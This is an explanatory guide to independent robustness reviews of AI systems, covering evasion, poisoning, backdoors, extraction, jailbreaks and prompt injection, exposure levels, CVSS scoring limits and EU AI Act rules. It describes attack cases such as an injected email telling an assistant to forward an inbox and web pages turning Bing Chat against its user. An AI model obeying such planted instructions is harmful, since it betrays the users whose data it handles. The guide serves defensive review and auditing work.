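# Independent review of how well deployed AI and machine learning systems withstand attack

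## What an independent robustness review is and which attacks it covers

In an independent robustness review, people who neither built an AI system nor gain from a favourable result assess how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. The system may be a malware detector, a face-recognition gate, a camera that inspects parts on a production line, or a chatbot or software agent built on a language model. It is robust to the extent that it keeps to acceptable behaviour during an attack, so someone has to write down beforehand what behaviour is acceptable.

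Researchers also use "robustness" to mean how well a system copes with natural changes such as image blur, poor light or a degrading sensor. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a study of what robustness audits should require, separates this from robustness against deliberate attack. A camera system that copes with fog may still fail when an attacker uses a sticker designed to exploit its classifier's weak spots.

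### The model and the system around it

A machine-learning model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input into an output. A training program goes through a large set of examples, such as photographs labeled "stop sign" or "speed limit", and adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The system is everything people put around the model to make a product, including the camera or upload form that supplies the inputs, the filters that screen them, the databases and programs the model can call on, and the staff who handle doubtful cases.

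Attackers break ordinary software mostly through bugs, which are coding mistakes that a programmer can find and patch. AI systems have bugs too, but a model can also fail when all the code around it works as intended. Marcus Comiter explains why in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center. Training picks out patterns in the examples, such as the red areas and letter shapes of a stop sign, and these patterns work well on inputs that resemble the examples but are brittle on others. No finite set of examples can cover every alteration an attacker could make, so a detector may have learned from stop signs in sun and shade, from the front and the side, but never from one with tape in exactly the wrong place. The model also has nothing but the examples to learn from, so an attacker who tampers with them corrupts the model.

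Comiter thought in 2019 that nobody could yet fix these weaknesses, and little had changed by 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but that no such proof exists for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by designing attacks specifically against them. Without a proof to check, a reviewer has to rely heavily on people trying to break the system.

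Reviewers should usually try to break the whole system, not just the model. A filter in front of a weak model may stop an attack that would otherwise succeed. An attacker can also gain far more from a model that has access to private files and can send email than from the same model with neither ability.

### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters its input so that it gives a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The standard example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a human driver would still recognize as a stop sign. Comiter describes a car's software mistaking the sign for a green light, while Vassilev and colleagues describe it being misread as a speed-limit sign. Someone who uploads a digital photograph can also change its pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice.

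Poisoning attacks corrupt a model during training. Comiter gives the example of a face-recognition door that should admit Alice but not Bob. An attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, and the finished system admits Bob as Alice. Poisoned data can also install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Backdoors are hard for a reviewer to detect because the reviewer does not know the trigger, and the model may pass every ordinary test.

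Other attackers try to get information out of the model. In model extraction, they work out details of its design or parameters. For example, a rival firm might subscribe to a paid image-recognition service and use its answers to reconstruct how the underlying model works. Attackers can also practise on a copy in private, and Comiter reported that attacks worked out on a copy carry over easily to the original. In training-data extraction, attackers get the model to reproduce material it was trained on. A model trained on hospital notes, for instance, might reveal part of a patient's record.

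The last two kinds of attack apply to language models. One is the jailbreak, in which a user's input gets the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to give instructions for making a poison, then provide them when the user rewords the request. A jailbreak is called universal when it works across many barred requests.

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in a prompt injection the user is normally the victim of someone who wrote text that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The injection can work because the model receives its proper instructions and the untrusted message as one run of text. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack through someone else's text indirect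 prompt injection, and use "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the hostile text.

Poisoning requires a way into the training data, the tape attack requires only access to a road sign, and extraction requires an account and time. Because these requirements differ so much, a reviewer starts by writing down who might attack, what they know, what they can do and what they want. These assumptions are the threat model, and readers need them to interpret the results.

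### Tests, red-team exercises and audits

People use these words loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that "audit" in particular has come to describe many different kinds of evaluation. An example with invented figures shows why the distinctions matter.

Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to catch listings for banned knives, and some sellers want to get past it. The developer claims that version 4 of the classifier will flag at least 95% of knife photographs, even if sellers alter them within certain limits. A seller may change every pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and may try 1,000 altered versions of each photograph, learning each time only whether the listing went through.

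That is a robustness claim, and it names the thing under review, the behaviour it should keep to, the attack condition and the pass mark. If any of these were missing, nobody could show the claim to be false. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when images carry random noise of a stated severity. The marketplace's classifier could pass that test and still fail this one, because evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness against another.

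A test produces observations. For example, testers might take 1,000 knife photographs, run an attack within the stated limits and count how many the classifier still flags. If it flags 970, they know that it caught 97% of these photographs under this attack.

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, including ones nobody foresaw. They are not limited to testing a single measurement. The marketplace's red team might discover that a seller can swap the photograph after the listing goes live, or that the upload form accepts short videos that never reach the classifier. Both are serious weaknesses in the system around the model. Neither would show whether the 95% figure is correct, and nor would a week of attacks that found nothing.

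An audit starts from the claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. The auditor checks whether the testers attacked version 4 or the version before, whether the attack was strong, and whether the 1,000 photographs look like what sellers really upload. If the test logs show that the attack gave up after 50 tries per photograph, when the claim allows 1,000 tries, the result of 970 doesn't count as a pass. The auditor then has to call the claim unsupported, even though the classifier may be perfectly good.

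*A Framework for Assurance Audits* holds that an effective external audit must also determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people who rely on it can act. Owotogbe and colleagues add that the auditor should make the scope and limits of the judgement explicit. In the marketplace case, that means stating that the verdict covers only small pixel changes to photographs.

Not every writer follows this usage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "assessment" as the umbrella term for evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit, as the paper uses the word, can involve both. Other researchers call almost any structured evaluation an audit. A buyer told that a product has been independently audited should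 therefore ask which claim the auditor judged and against what pass mark.

### Who reviews, and what they can see

Reviewers are usually labelled by their relation to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, defines first-party, second-party and third-party audits. First-party audits are done inside the organisation that developed the system. Second-party audits are done by its contractors, including the big accounting and consulting firms. Third-party audits are done by independent organisations that have no contract with the developer.

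Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, count private auditors paid by the developer as third parties, provided that strict safeguards protect the auditors' independence. They also want other ways of paying auditors explored. A consultancy hired by the marketplace would thus be a second party under one definition and could be a third party under the other, so readers cannot tell from the label on a report who paid for it.

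Outside review is needed partly because a developer that wants to launch has a financial reason to find its own product safe enough. Developers can also miss problems without acting in bad faith. Brundage and colleagues cite the tendency of close-knit teams to keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a trade-off between independence and access. Internal auditors have privileged access to documents and data, but their independence is doubtful, while third parties may have to rely on publicly available data.

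*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms now in common use for what a reviewer can see. With black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs and sees outputs, like a seller uploading photographs to find out which ones get through. With white-box access, the reviewer can also examine the model's parameters and internal computations, and retrain the model experimentally. Grey-box access falls between the two and reveals some of the internals, to varying degrees. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. The marketplace's auditor would have needed outside-the-box access to learn that the attack stopped after 50 tries.

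*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs are concrete evidence about the system under review. Casper and colleagues object only to relying on black-box access alone. For one, when a system has safeguards, a reviewer working from outside cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it.

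### Comiter's proposal of 2019

Comiter's Belfer Center report was an early call for policymakers to have AI systems assessed for their vulnerability to attack before use. He proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for card payments, whose first element was an "AI suitability test". Anyone planning to adopt an AI system would answer five questions: what value it adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without the system, and whether an alternative without AI exists. They would then decide how far to rely on AI, from full autonomy through human oversight to not using it.

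Comiter's example is a social network's filter for extremist content. The filter can be attacked, but a successful attack leaves the network no worse off than having no filter, and perhaps nothing else can handle the volume. He would therefore keep it and have people check it periodically. He was more doubtful about a military system that recognises enemy aircraft, because the enemy can use its own aircraft to build a similar dataset and prepare an attack without stealing anything. He wanted the tests applied to systems already in service as well. Compliance would be compulsory for government and high-risk private uses and optional for the rest.

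Under his scheme, adopters would run the suitability test themselves, with guidelines from regulators and outside advice if they wanted it. Independent review is not part of the scheme. He mentions a trusted third-party auditor only when discussing drawbacks, as a way to check a system's fairness without publishing data and models that would help attackers.

Since then, the European Union has written robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems into Article 15 of its AI Act. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested leading models before release and found problems that, according to Brundage and colleagues, the developers then addressed. Comiter was writing mainly about altered inputs and poisoned data, but reviewers now also have to deal with chatbots that any member of the public can try to jailbreak and agents that a stranger's web page can turn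 against their users.

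## Working out how an attacker can reach the system

A review starts with a written account of the system's exposure, which means how easily, how often and with what knowledge an attacker can reach it. Without that account, nobody can tell whether a real attacker could use a weakness that testers find in a laboratory.

It helps to draw the system twice, once as the product in use and once with the environment where engineers built the model, because the first drawing alone leaves out everyone who can tamper with the product before it goes live. *AI Threats*, a chapter from a No Starch Press book on AI security, has an example of each. The first shows the user's browser, the login check, the interface that passes requests to the model, and the databases behind it. Dashed lines mark where trust changes, because the owner controls the databases but not what arrives from a browser. The second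 adds the data the engineers collected, the outside code they imported, and the remote login that administrators use to replace the model.

### Five questions about exposure

The reviewer needs to know who can send inputs to the system, how many they can send, and how anonymously. Attackers often work by trial and error, so the number of tries can matter as much as skill. If one rewording in a thousand gets past a chatbot's refusals, and each try is independent, an attacker has about a 2% chance of getting through in 20 tries and about a 63% chance in 1,000. A limit per account helps only if people can't open new accounts at will, which the reviewer can test by trying to open fifty.

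How much an attacker can learn depends partly on what the system shows in response to each attempt. A face-recognition gate that displays a match score lets an attacker learn whether each change to a photograph helped. A gate that only opens or stays shut reveals much less. Owners sometimes reveal more than they intend. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe a spam filter from the company Proofpoint that left metadata in the emails it handled. Outsiders used the metadata to build an imitation of the filter, worked out an attack on the imitation, and then used that attack against the real filter.

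If the system reads content that outsiders can write, people without an account can reach it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) includes two cases from 2023. In one, researchers planted instructions in a web page that turned Microsoft's Bing Chat into a tool for extracting personal details from its user, who only had to chat while the page was open. In the other, a hostile website took over a ChatGPT session through a plugin and stole the conversation history. Both demonstrations prove that the route existed, but not that criminals were using it. Outside content can also get in through training. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users while it was in use, and they taught it to post racist tweets.

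An attacker may be able to get a copy of the model because the developer published it or installed it on customers' machines, or because someone stole it. Raff and colleagues mention a face-recognition company whose badly configured web service let anyone download its training data and code. An attacker may need only a near copy. Many vision systems start from networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, so an outsider can guess part of their design.

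To establish what an attacker could do through a compromised system, the reviewer lists the files it can open, the messages it can send, the machines it controls, and the decisions people make based on its answers. These capabilities affect both the damage an attacker could do and the attacker's reach. If an assistant gains permission to send email, for example, an attacker can use it to get stolen material out and to see whether an attack worked.

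The owner's staff can answer most of these questions from memory, but some of their answers will be out of date. Configuration files, access logs and a trial sign-up are better evidence.

### Five levels of exposure

The answers place most systems at one of five levels.

1. Isolated systems have no connection to an outside network. To reach one, an attacker needs an insider, a supplier or an object that the system's sensors will pick up. There are usually few tries and little feedback.
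2. Internal systems that read outside content take requests only from staff, but the emails, invoices or web pages they process may come from anyone. Outsiders can send hostile documents and prompt injections in quantity, mostly without seeing what becomes of them.
3. Services for identified users are open to people whose identity the owner has checked, for instance through a contract or a payment card. These users can probe the model, study its answers and try to extract a copy. The owner can count their queries, cut them off and perhaps sue them.
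4. Services open to anyone allow the same attacks from throwaway accounts, or with no account at all. Attackers can automate their search and publish whatever works, and a banned user can come back under another name.
5. Models whose parameters are in attackers' hands include open-weight models, which the developer has published, and models shipped inside a product. Attackers can calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect, practise without anyone noticing, and retrain their copy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has observed that safeguards hold far less once attackers can change the weights.

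Retraining matters more for some level 5 systems than for others. Someone who alters their own copy of a malware detector changes nothing on other people's machines, so the main danger is that they can practise attacks on it. With an open-weight language model, the altered copy may be what the attacker wants, because it will answer requests the original refused.

A system can also belong to two levels. If a company builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model, attackers can develop a jailbreak on their own copy and then try it on the chatbot, so the reviewer should plan for level 5 as well as level 4. A higher level doesn't always mean greater danger, since a level 2 assistant with access to the payroll may deserve more concern than a level 4 chatbot that can only give opening hours.

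### Why "offline" can mislead

Owners sometimes say that a system is offline and conclude that nobody can attack it. They may mean that it has no network connection (level 1) or that the model runs on the user's own device instead of a server (level 5).

An attacker can reach even a system with no network connection through the data and software it takes in. A camera photographs whatever passes in front of it, so anyone who can put an object there can attempt an evasion attack. The model itself may also have been altered before it was installed. In July 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, researchers at the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to give false information and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. A factory that installs such a model from a memory stick installs the fault too, even if its network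 is isolated. Updates and imported code can bring in faults the same way.

Attackers can also get in through insiders, including loyal ones. No Starch Press gives the example of a mining company that lost millions of dollars in 2024. Almost a year earlier, its chief executive had stayed abroad in a fake hotel, which criminals had fitted out with a lobby, room service and compromised Wi-Fi to get into guests' computers. A laptop used on such Wi-Fi and later plugged into an isolated network connects the two networks. Few attackers will go to that expense, and the threat model should state whether the system's owner faces any who would.

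When a model runs on the user's device, the user's data can stay there and the product works without a connection, but an attacker can get a copy of the model too. Raff and colleagues describe how outsiders took apart the antivirus product Cylance, which used a machine-learning detector together with a list of features that marked a file as harmless. They added material from that list to malicious files, and the detector passed the files as harmless. Anyone could have done this, because antivirus companies sell to home users. An attacker with a copy can also run thousands of tries in an afternoon, and the company has no log of them.

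### Four example systems

The four systems below are invented, and between them they cover most of the range.

An online retailer's website has a support chatbot that uses the public help pages to answer questions and has no access to customers' accounts. An engineering consultancy gives its staff an assistant that reads and summarises all incoming email, searches the shared folders and can send files. A manufacturer of brake brackets uses a camera and a classifier to reject cracked brackets. The system runs on an isolated factory network, and a contractor brings updates on a memory stick every quarter. A security company sells a malware detector that runs on customers' machines, with the model file included in the product.

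| | Support chatbot | Email assistant | Inspection classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send inputs? | Anyone, with no account and no practical limit | Staff, and anyone who emails the firm | Operators, and suppliers of brackets through the brackets themselves | Anyone who installs the product, without limit |
| What does the attacker see? | Every reply in full | Usually nothing, unless the assistant sends something out | Which batches the factory returns, days later | Every verdict, at once and in private |
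| Does it read outsiders' content? | Only what users type | Yes, every incoming message and attachment | No text, but it photographs objects that outsiders made | Yes, every file it scans |
| Can the attacker get a copy? | Only by theft or extraction | Only by theft from the company that hosts the model | Only through the contractor or an insider | Yes, with the product |
| What can it do if turned? | Give false or offensive answers in the retailer's name | Send confidential files to a stranger | Pass cracked brackets | Let malware run, or block a harmless program |
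| Level | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The chatbot is far easier to reach than the assistant but can do far less harm. A dishonest supplier has a motive to attack the inspection classifier, a way to send it inputs and some feedback, even though this system looks the safest. A supplier that delivers one batch a week can run about 50 experiments a year, each using up a batch of brackets. An attacker working on the detector can run more than 50 free experiments in a minute.

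### How conventional scoring grades reach

Security teams already have a standard way to grade reach. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates flaws in software from 0 to 10 for severity. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident-response teams, maintains it. One of its components, the attack vector, records how close an attacker has to get, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines four values:

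- Network: the attacker can exploit the flaw from across a network, possibly from anywhere on the internet.
- Adjacent: the attacker must be nearby or on the same limited network, for instance within Bluetooth range.
- Local: the attacker must already have access to the machine, or must trick someone into an action such as opening a malicious document.
- Physical: the attacker must touch or manipulate the vulnerable system.

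Network is the most severe value and Physical the least, on the assumption that more people can attack over a network than can physically access a device. This grading works well for the support chatbot, which gets Network because anyone on the internet can reach it. If the retailer later required a free account, analysts would generally not count that as a barrier, because FIRST discounts accounts that attackers can create for themselves.

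The email assistant is harder to grade. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) advises analysts to grade a flaw in the way a program handles documents as Local, however the document arrives. That makes sense for a PDF reader, where the victim has to open the file. The assistant, however, processes every message on arrival, so a remote attacker can reach it without anyone opening anything. An analyst who followed the guide's document example would enter Local, but another could argue for Network, which would change the score.

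The attack on the inspection classifier fits none of the four values. A supplier who marks a bracket never touches the camera or the computer, so Physical doesn't apply, and has no access to the network or the machine, so the other three don't apply either. The taped stop sign raises the same difficulty.

CVSS has no place to record that the malware detector's attackers can search in private, for as long as they like, for an input that works. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly, and the CVSS measure of attack complexity ignores how much time or how many attempts an attack takes. This is prudent for an ordinary bug, since one person may find it and thousands may then use it. But someone attacking a model often has to search for a working input, and the number of tries and the feedback from each affect whether the search succeeds.

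Organisations can adjust the basic score for their own circumstances. An older edition of FIRST's *User Guide* suggests using a modified attack vector for systems entirely behind a firewall. The current guide recommends recording whether each machine faces the internet or only the internal network, and combining that record with vulnerability scan results. It makes sense to keep the answers to the five exposure questions in the same record.

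Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other scoring schemes on 56 attacks against language models, eight of each of seven types. The scores varied little between attacks, which the researchers took as evidence that the schemes suit such attacks badly. This evidence is weak because three language models assigned the scores and the researchers only checked their reasoning. Averaging three graders' scores also narrows the spread by itself. The models' grades were close to published ones when the researchers compared them, but the comparison covered only nine ordinary software flaws, whose published grades the models may have seen in training.

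CVSS still suits ordinary bugs in the software around a model. A reviewer who reports a CVSS score for an attack on the model itself should include the answers to the exposure questions with it.

### The case for managing risk without a robust model

Once owners know how attackers can reach a system, they may decide to block the route and leave the model as it is. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations should do this. They first circulated the argument in 2023 and published a revised version at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2025.

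Their case rests on cost. Training a model to resist altered inputs can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the result is usually less accurate on honest inputs. To find out when that is worthwhile, they compare the expected cost of errors per prediction. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume the worst about the ordinary model, that every attack on it succeeds, and the best about the robust one, that an attack fools it no more often than an honest input would. The two models then cost the same when

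cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

The left side of the equation adds the ordinary model's usual errors to a loss on every attack, and the right side applies the robust model's slightly higher error rate to all inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to z = A × p. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

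The extra cost of training makes the robust model harder to justify. If that cost is D per prediction, each error must cost at least D ÷ (Ap − z) for the robust model to be worth using. If z exceeds Ap, the robust model is never worth using, however much an error costs. With the same figures and a loss of half a point, an error would have to cost about 222 times D.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. A bank can often recover a loan it made by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same equation, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points instead of 0.95.

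They then judge which attacks an average company should expect. They consider evasion realistic for attackers with limited knowledge of the model, but poisoning unrealistic in most cases. They think extraction of private training data can be prevented by other means, such as adding carefully measured noise to the answers. They consider attacks that require full knowledge of the model impractical, because anyone with that much access has easier options. For instance, a criminal who can alter a hospital scan undetected could alter the patient's record instead.

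For the attacks that remain, Raff and colleagues prefer changes around the model. An owner can require a payment card at sign-up, add hand-written rules, or retrain every quarter so that old attacks stop working. Sometimes a different design removes the problem. Fraudsters took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office by animating stolen photographs to pass its face-recognition check. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key.

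They make exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. Their case studies also suggest that robust models help most after a data theft and when the model ships to users who can take it apart. By their argument, then, the malware detector needs a robust model, and Cylance's maker reportedly made robust methods part of its fix.

The argument is persuasive for an ordinary business classifier behind a login. Its evidence is thinner than its tables make it look, because the likelihoods are the researchers' own judgement and there are only eight case studies. A successful evasion can also look like a normal input, so the shortage of recorded attacks is only mildly reassuring. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who knew everything. A one-in-three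 chance may deter someone who risks arrest on failure, but it is more than enough for a spammer.

They also don't discuss prompt injection, the main threat to the email assistant. Their preference for changing the system around the model still seems to apply, since nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore hostile instructions. But their barriers don't apply, because the consultancy can't demand a payment card from everyone who emails it. It would have to limit what the assistant can do.

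If the system's owner relies on barriers such as sign-up checks or regular retraining to hinder attackers, the reviewer has to attack those too. The reviewer might try to sign up with prepaid cards, or check whether last quarter's attack still works on the retrained model.

### When exposure changes after launch

The cost calculation treats the share of inputs that are attacks as fixed, but an owner can change that share without changing the model. Suppose a firm builds a document classifier for its own clerks. The classifier is 95% accurate, one input in 10,000 is hostile, and a robust version would lose 2 points of accuracy. With equal costs, the largest acceptable loss is about 0.01 points, so the firm is right to decline the robust version. A year later it opens the classifier to the public, and 5% of inputs are now attacks. The largest acceptable loss is now 4.75 points, so the robust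 version would be the better choice, leaving aside the cost of training.

Raff and colleagues argue that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option left, so robustness belongs in the long-term plan. But an owner can also change a system's exposure overnight. The retailer might let its chatbot look up customers' orders, or the consultancy might let its assistant answer routine emails on its own, which would show attackers how it responds. The factory might connect its inspection network to the internet so that the contractor can maintain it remotely. In each case the model stays the same, so its old test results still look valid.

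Random checks on inputs, which Raff and colleagues recommend for every system, can catch a gradual change. If staff examine 1,000 random inputs and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.3% of the traffic in that period, provided they would recognise an attack. The figure doesn't cover the following month, when someone may publish a working attack method. The maker of a detector that runs offline may have no inputs to check.

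The written account should therefore name the barriers each decision depends on. If the owner chose an ordinary model because every user must register a payment card, the marketing department needs to know that before it offers a free trial. If the trial goes badly, the owner can restore the card check in a day. But it can't recall published weights, so it has to settle the question of robustness before releasing them.

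## Checking what laws and standards require

Few laws require anyone to test an AI system by attacking it, and fewer require the tester to be an outsider. More often, the law requires a check of documents, management procedures or a company's promises. Before commissioning a review, the owner needs to know whether the law requires one, from what date, who may carry it out and what they must check.

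What laws and standards require depends on where the provider sells the system, what the system is for and, in the United States, how large the developer is. How easily attackers can reach the system makes little difference. Under European law, for example, a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd goes through the same assessment whether it runs on an isolated network or on the internet.

### What the European Union requires of high-risk systems

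The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recognising people from a distance, ranking job applicants, scoring credit or assessing asylum claims. Others are high-risk because they are products such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products, and existing product law requires a third party to assess them.

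Guides written before July 2026 are partly out of date, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many details. Official web pages can also be out of date. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, on how to assess high-risk systems, carries a notice that its text does not yet include the amendments.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a provider might handle with a backup system, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A certificate of "robustness" in the Act's sense may therefore not cover attacks at all.

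The cybersecurity paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates a pre-trained component
- adversarial examples, or model evasion
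- attacks on confidentiality
- model flaws.

The list does not include jailbreaks or prompt injections by name. A prompt injection fits the general rule well, since a stranger is altering what the system does. A jailbreak fits less clearly, because a user with an account is arguably not an unauthorised third party. A reviewer should include both in the review's scope rather than argue about whether the list covers them.

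Article 15 sets no pass mark and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

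The technical measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so exposure matters here. A provider can use its written account of exposure to explain why it limited the number of attempts per user but did not train a robust model, and a reviewer can use the same account to dispute that choice.

Some providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the Act's essential requirements counts as meeting those cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The reviewer should check whether the declaration deals with poisoning and adversarial examples or only with ordinary software flaws.

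### When a notified body must do the checking

The Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. The provider sometimes does this alone and sometimes must bring in a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has designated. Article 43 sets different rules for three groups.

- **Biometric systems in Annex III.** These identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, or the Commission's substitute for them, called common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the public authority that supervises the market does the notified body's job.
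- **All other Annex III systems.** The provider assesses itself, and no notified body takes part.
- **Regulated products.** The provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. If product law lets a manufacturer skip the outside assessor by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still do so, provided it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system itself.

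The Act can classify two face-recognition systems differently because of a small difference in purpose, even though an attacker might fool both with the same pair of printed glasses. A system that searches a crowd for wanted people is in the biometric group. A gate that only confirms that an employee matches the photograph on their pass is not, because the Act excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity.

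Self-assessment can involve little scrutiny. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and checks its design and development process. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applications, and applicants learn to hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. The tool is high-risk and Article 15 applies to it, but nobody outside the company has to test it against this attack before it goes on sale.

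Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body also starts with documents, examining the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, and must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can get access to the trained model, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed. A notified body can therefore approve a system that nobody outside the company has attacked, so a buyer should ask what tests the body ran.

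The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment that a high-risk system needs under Article 43 if the system's provider also made the general-purpose model underneath it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. The Office must delegate the assessment to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. This arrangement excludes systems covered by product law and a few other systems.

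The product rules are hard to apply to the inspection classifier for brake brackets. Since July 2026, AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of quality control does not count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. Passing a cracked bracket would surely endanger someone, but the classifier stays in the factory and never becomes part of the brake, so it is probably not high-risk unless it is a safety component of a machine. Machinery is now regulated separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

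The retailer's chatbot and the consultancy's email assistant are not high-risk in their present uses, but the assistant would be high-risk if the consultancy used it to sort job applications. The malware detector is not normally high-risk either, but the Cyber Resilience Act covers it directly and classes antivirus software as an "important" product. From December 2027, the detector's maker will need an outside assessor to check that it complies with that Act, unless the maker follows recognised standards.

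### Postponed dates and missing standards

The European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU cited delays in producing standards and establishing national authorities. Article 43, which covers conformity assessment, was not postponed, but the requirements that an assessment checks do not apply until those dates.

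A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An old design can therefore stay outside the rules while attacks on it improve, and the owner has to decide whether to have it reviewed anyway. A system that has already been assessed needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified.

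The most relevant standard for attacks is prEN 18282, on the cybersecurity of AI systems. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. Its scope, given on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page, repeats Article 15's list of attacks and includes "objective criteria" for decisions about technical solutions. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) marks the draft as not harmonised under the AI Act in its listing for *prEN 18282*. A draft on quality management, *prEN 18286*, is further along, and CEN's listing gave a planned publication date of 31 January 2027.

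This delay affects whether biometric providers can assess themselves. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist when the rules start to apply, all of these providers will need a notified body. If suitable standards are available by then, providers that fully apply them can do their own assessment. A provider planning a launch in early 2028 should check the EU's Official Journal, which publishes the references of harmonised standards, before deciding that it does not need a notified body.

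### A ban that depends on resistance to circumvention

One new rule applies to systems that are not high-risk, and it takes effect earlier, on 2 December 2026. It bars providers from marketing AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such output. It also covers systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

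The European Union explains that adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output they are meant to block, or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable ways of getting round them. If someone gets round them, the provider must take reasonable corrective action, and what is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so it has to do more before release.

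This comes close to a legal duty to withstand jailbreaks, but it sets no numerical pass mark and does not require outside review. The ban allows red-teaming to check compliance where national law recognises a defence for such testing. Testers should take legal advice before they begin, because the test outputs may be illegal.

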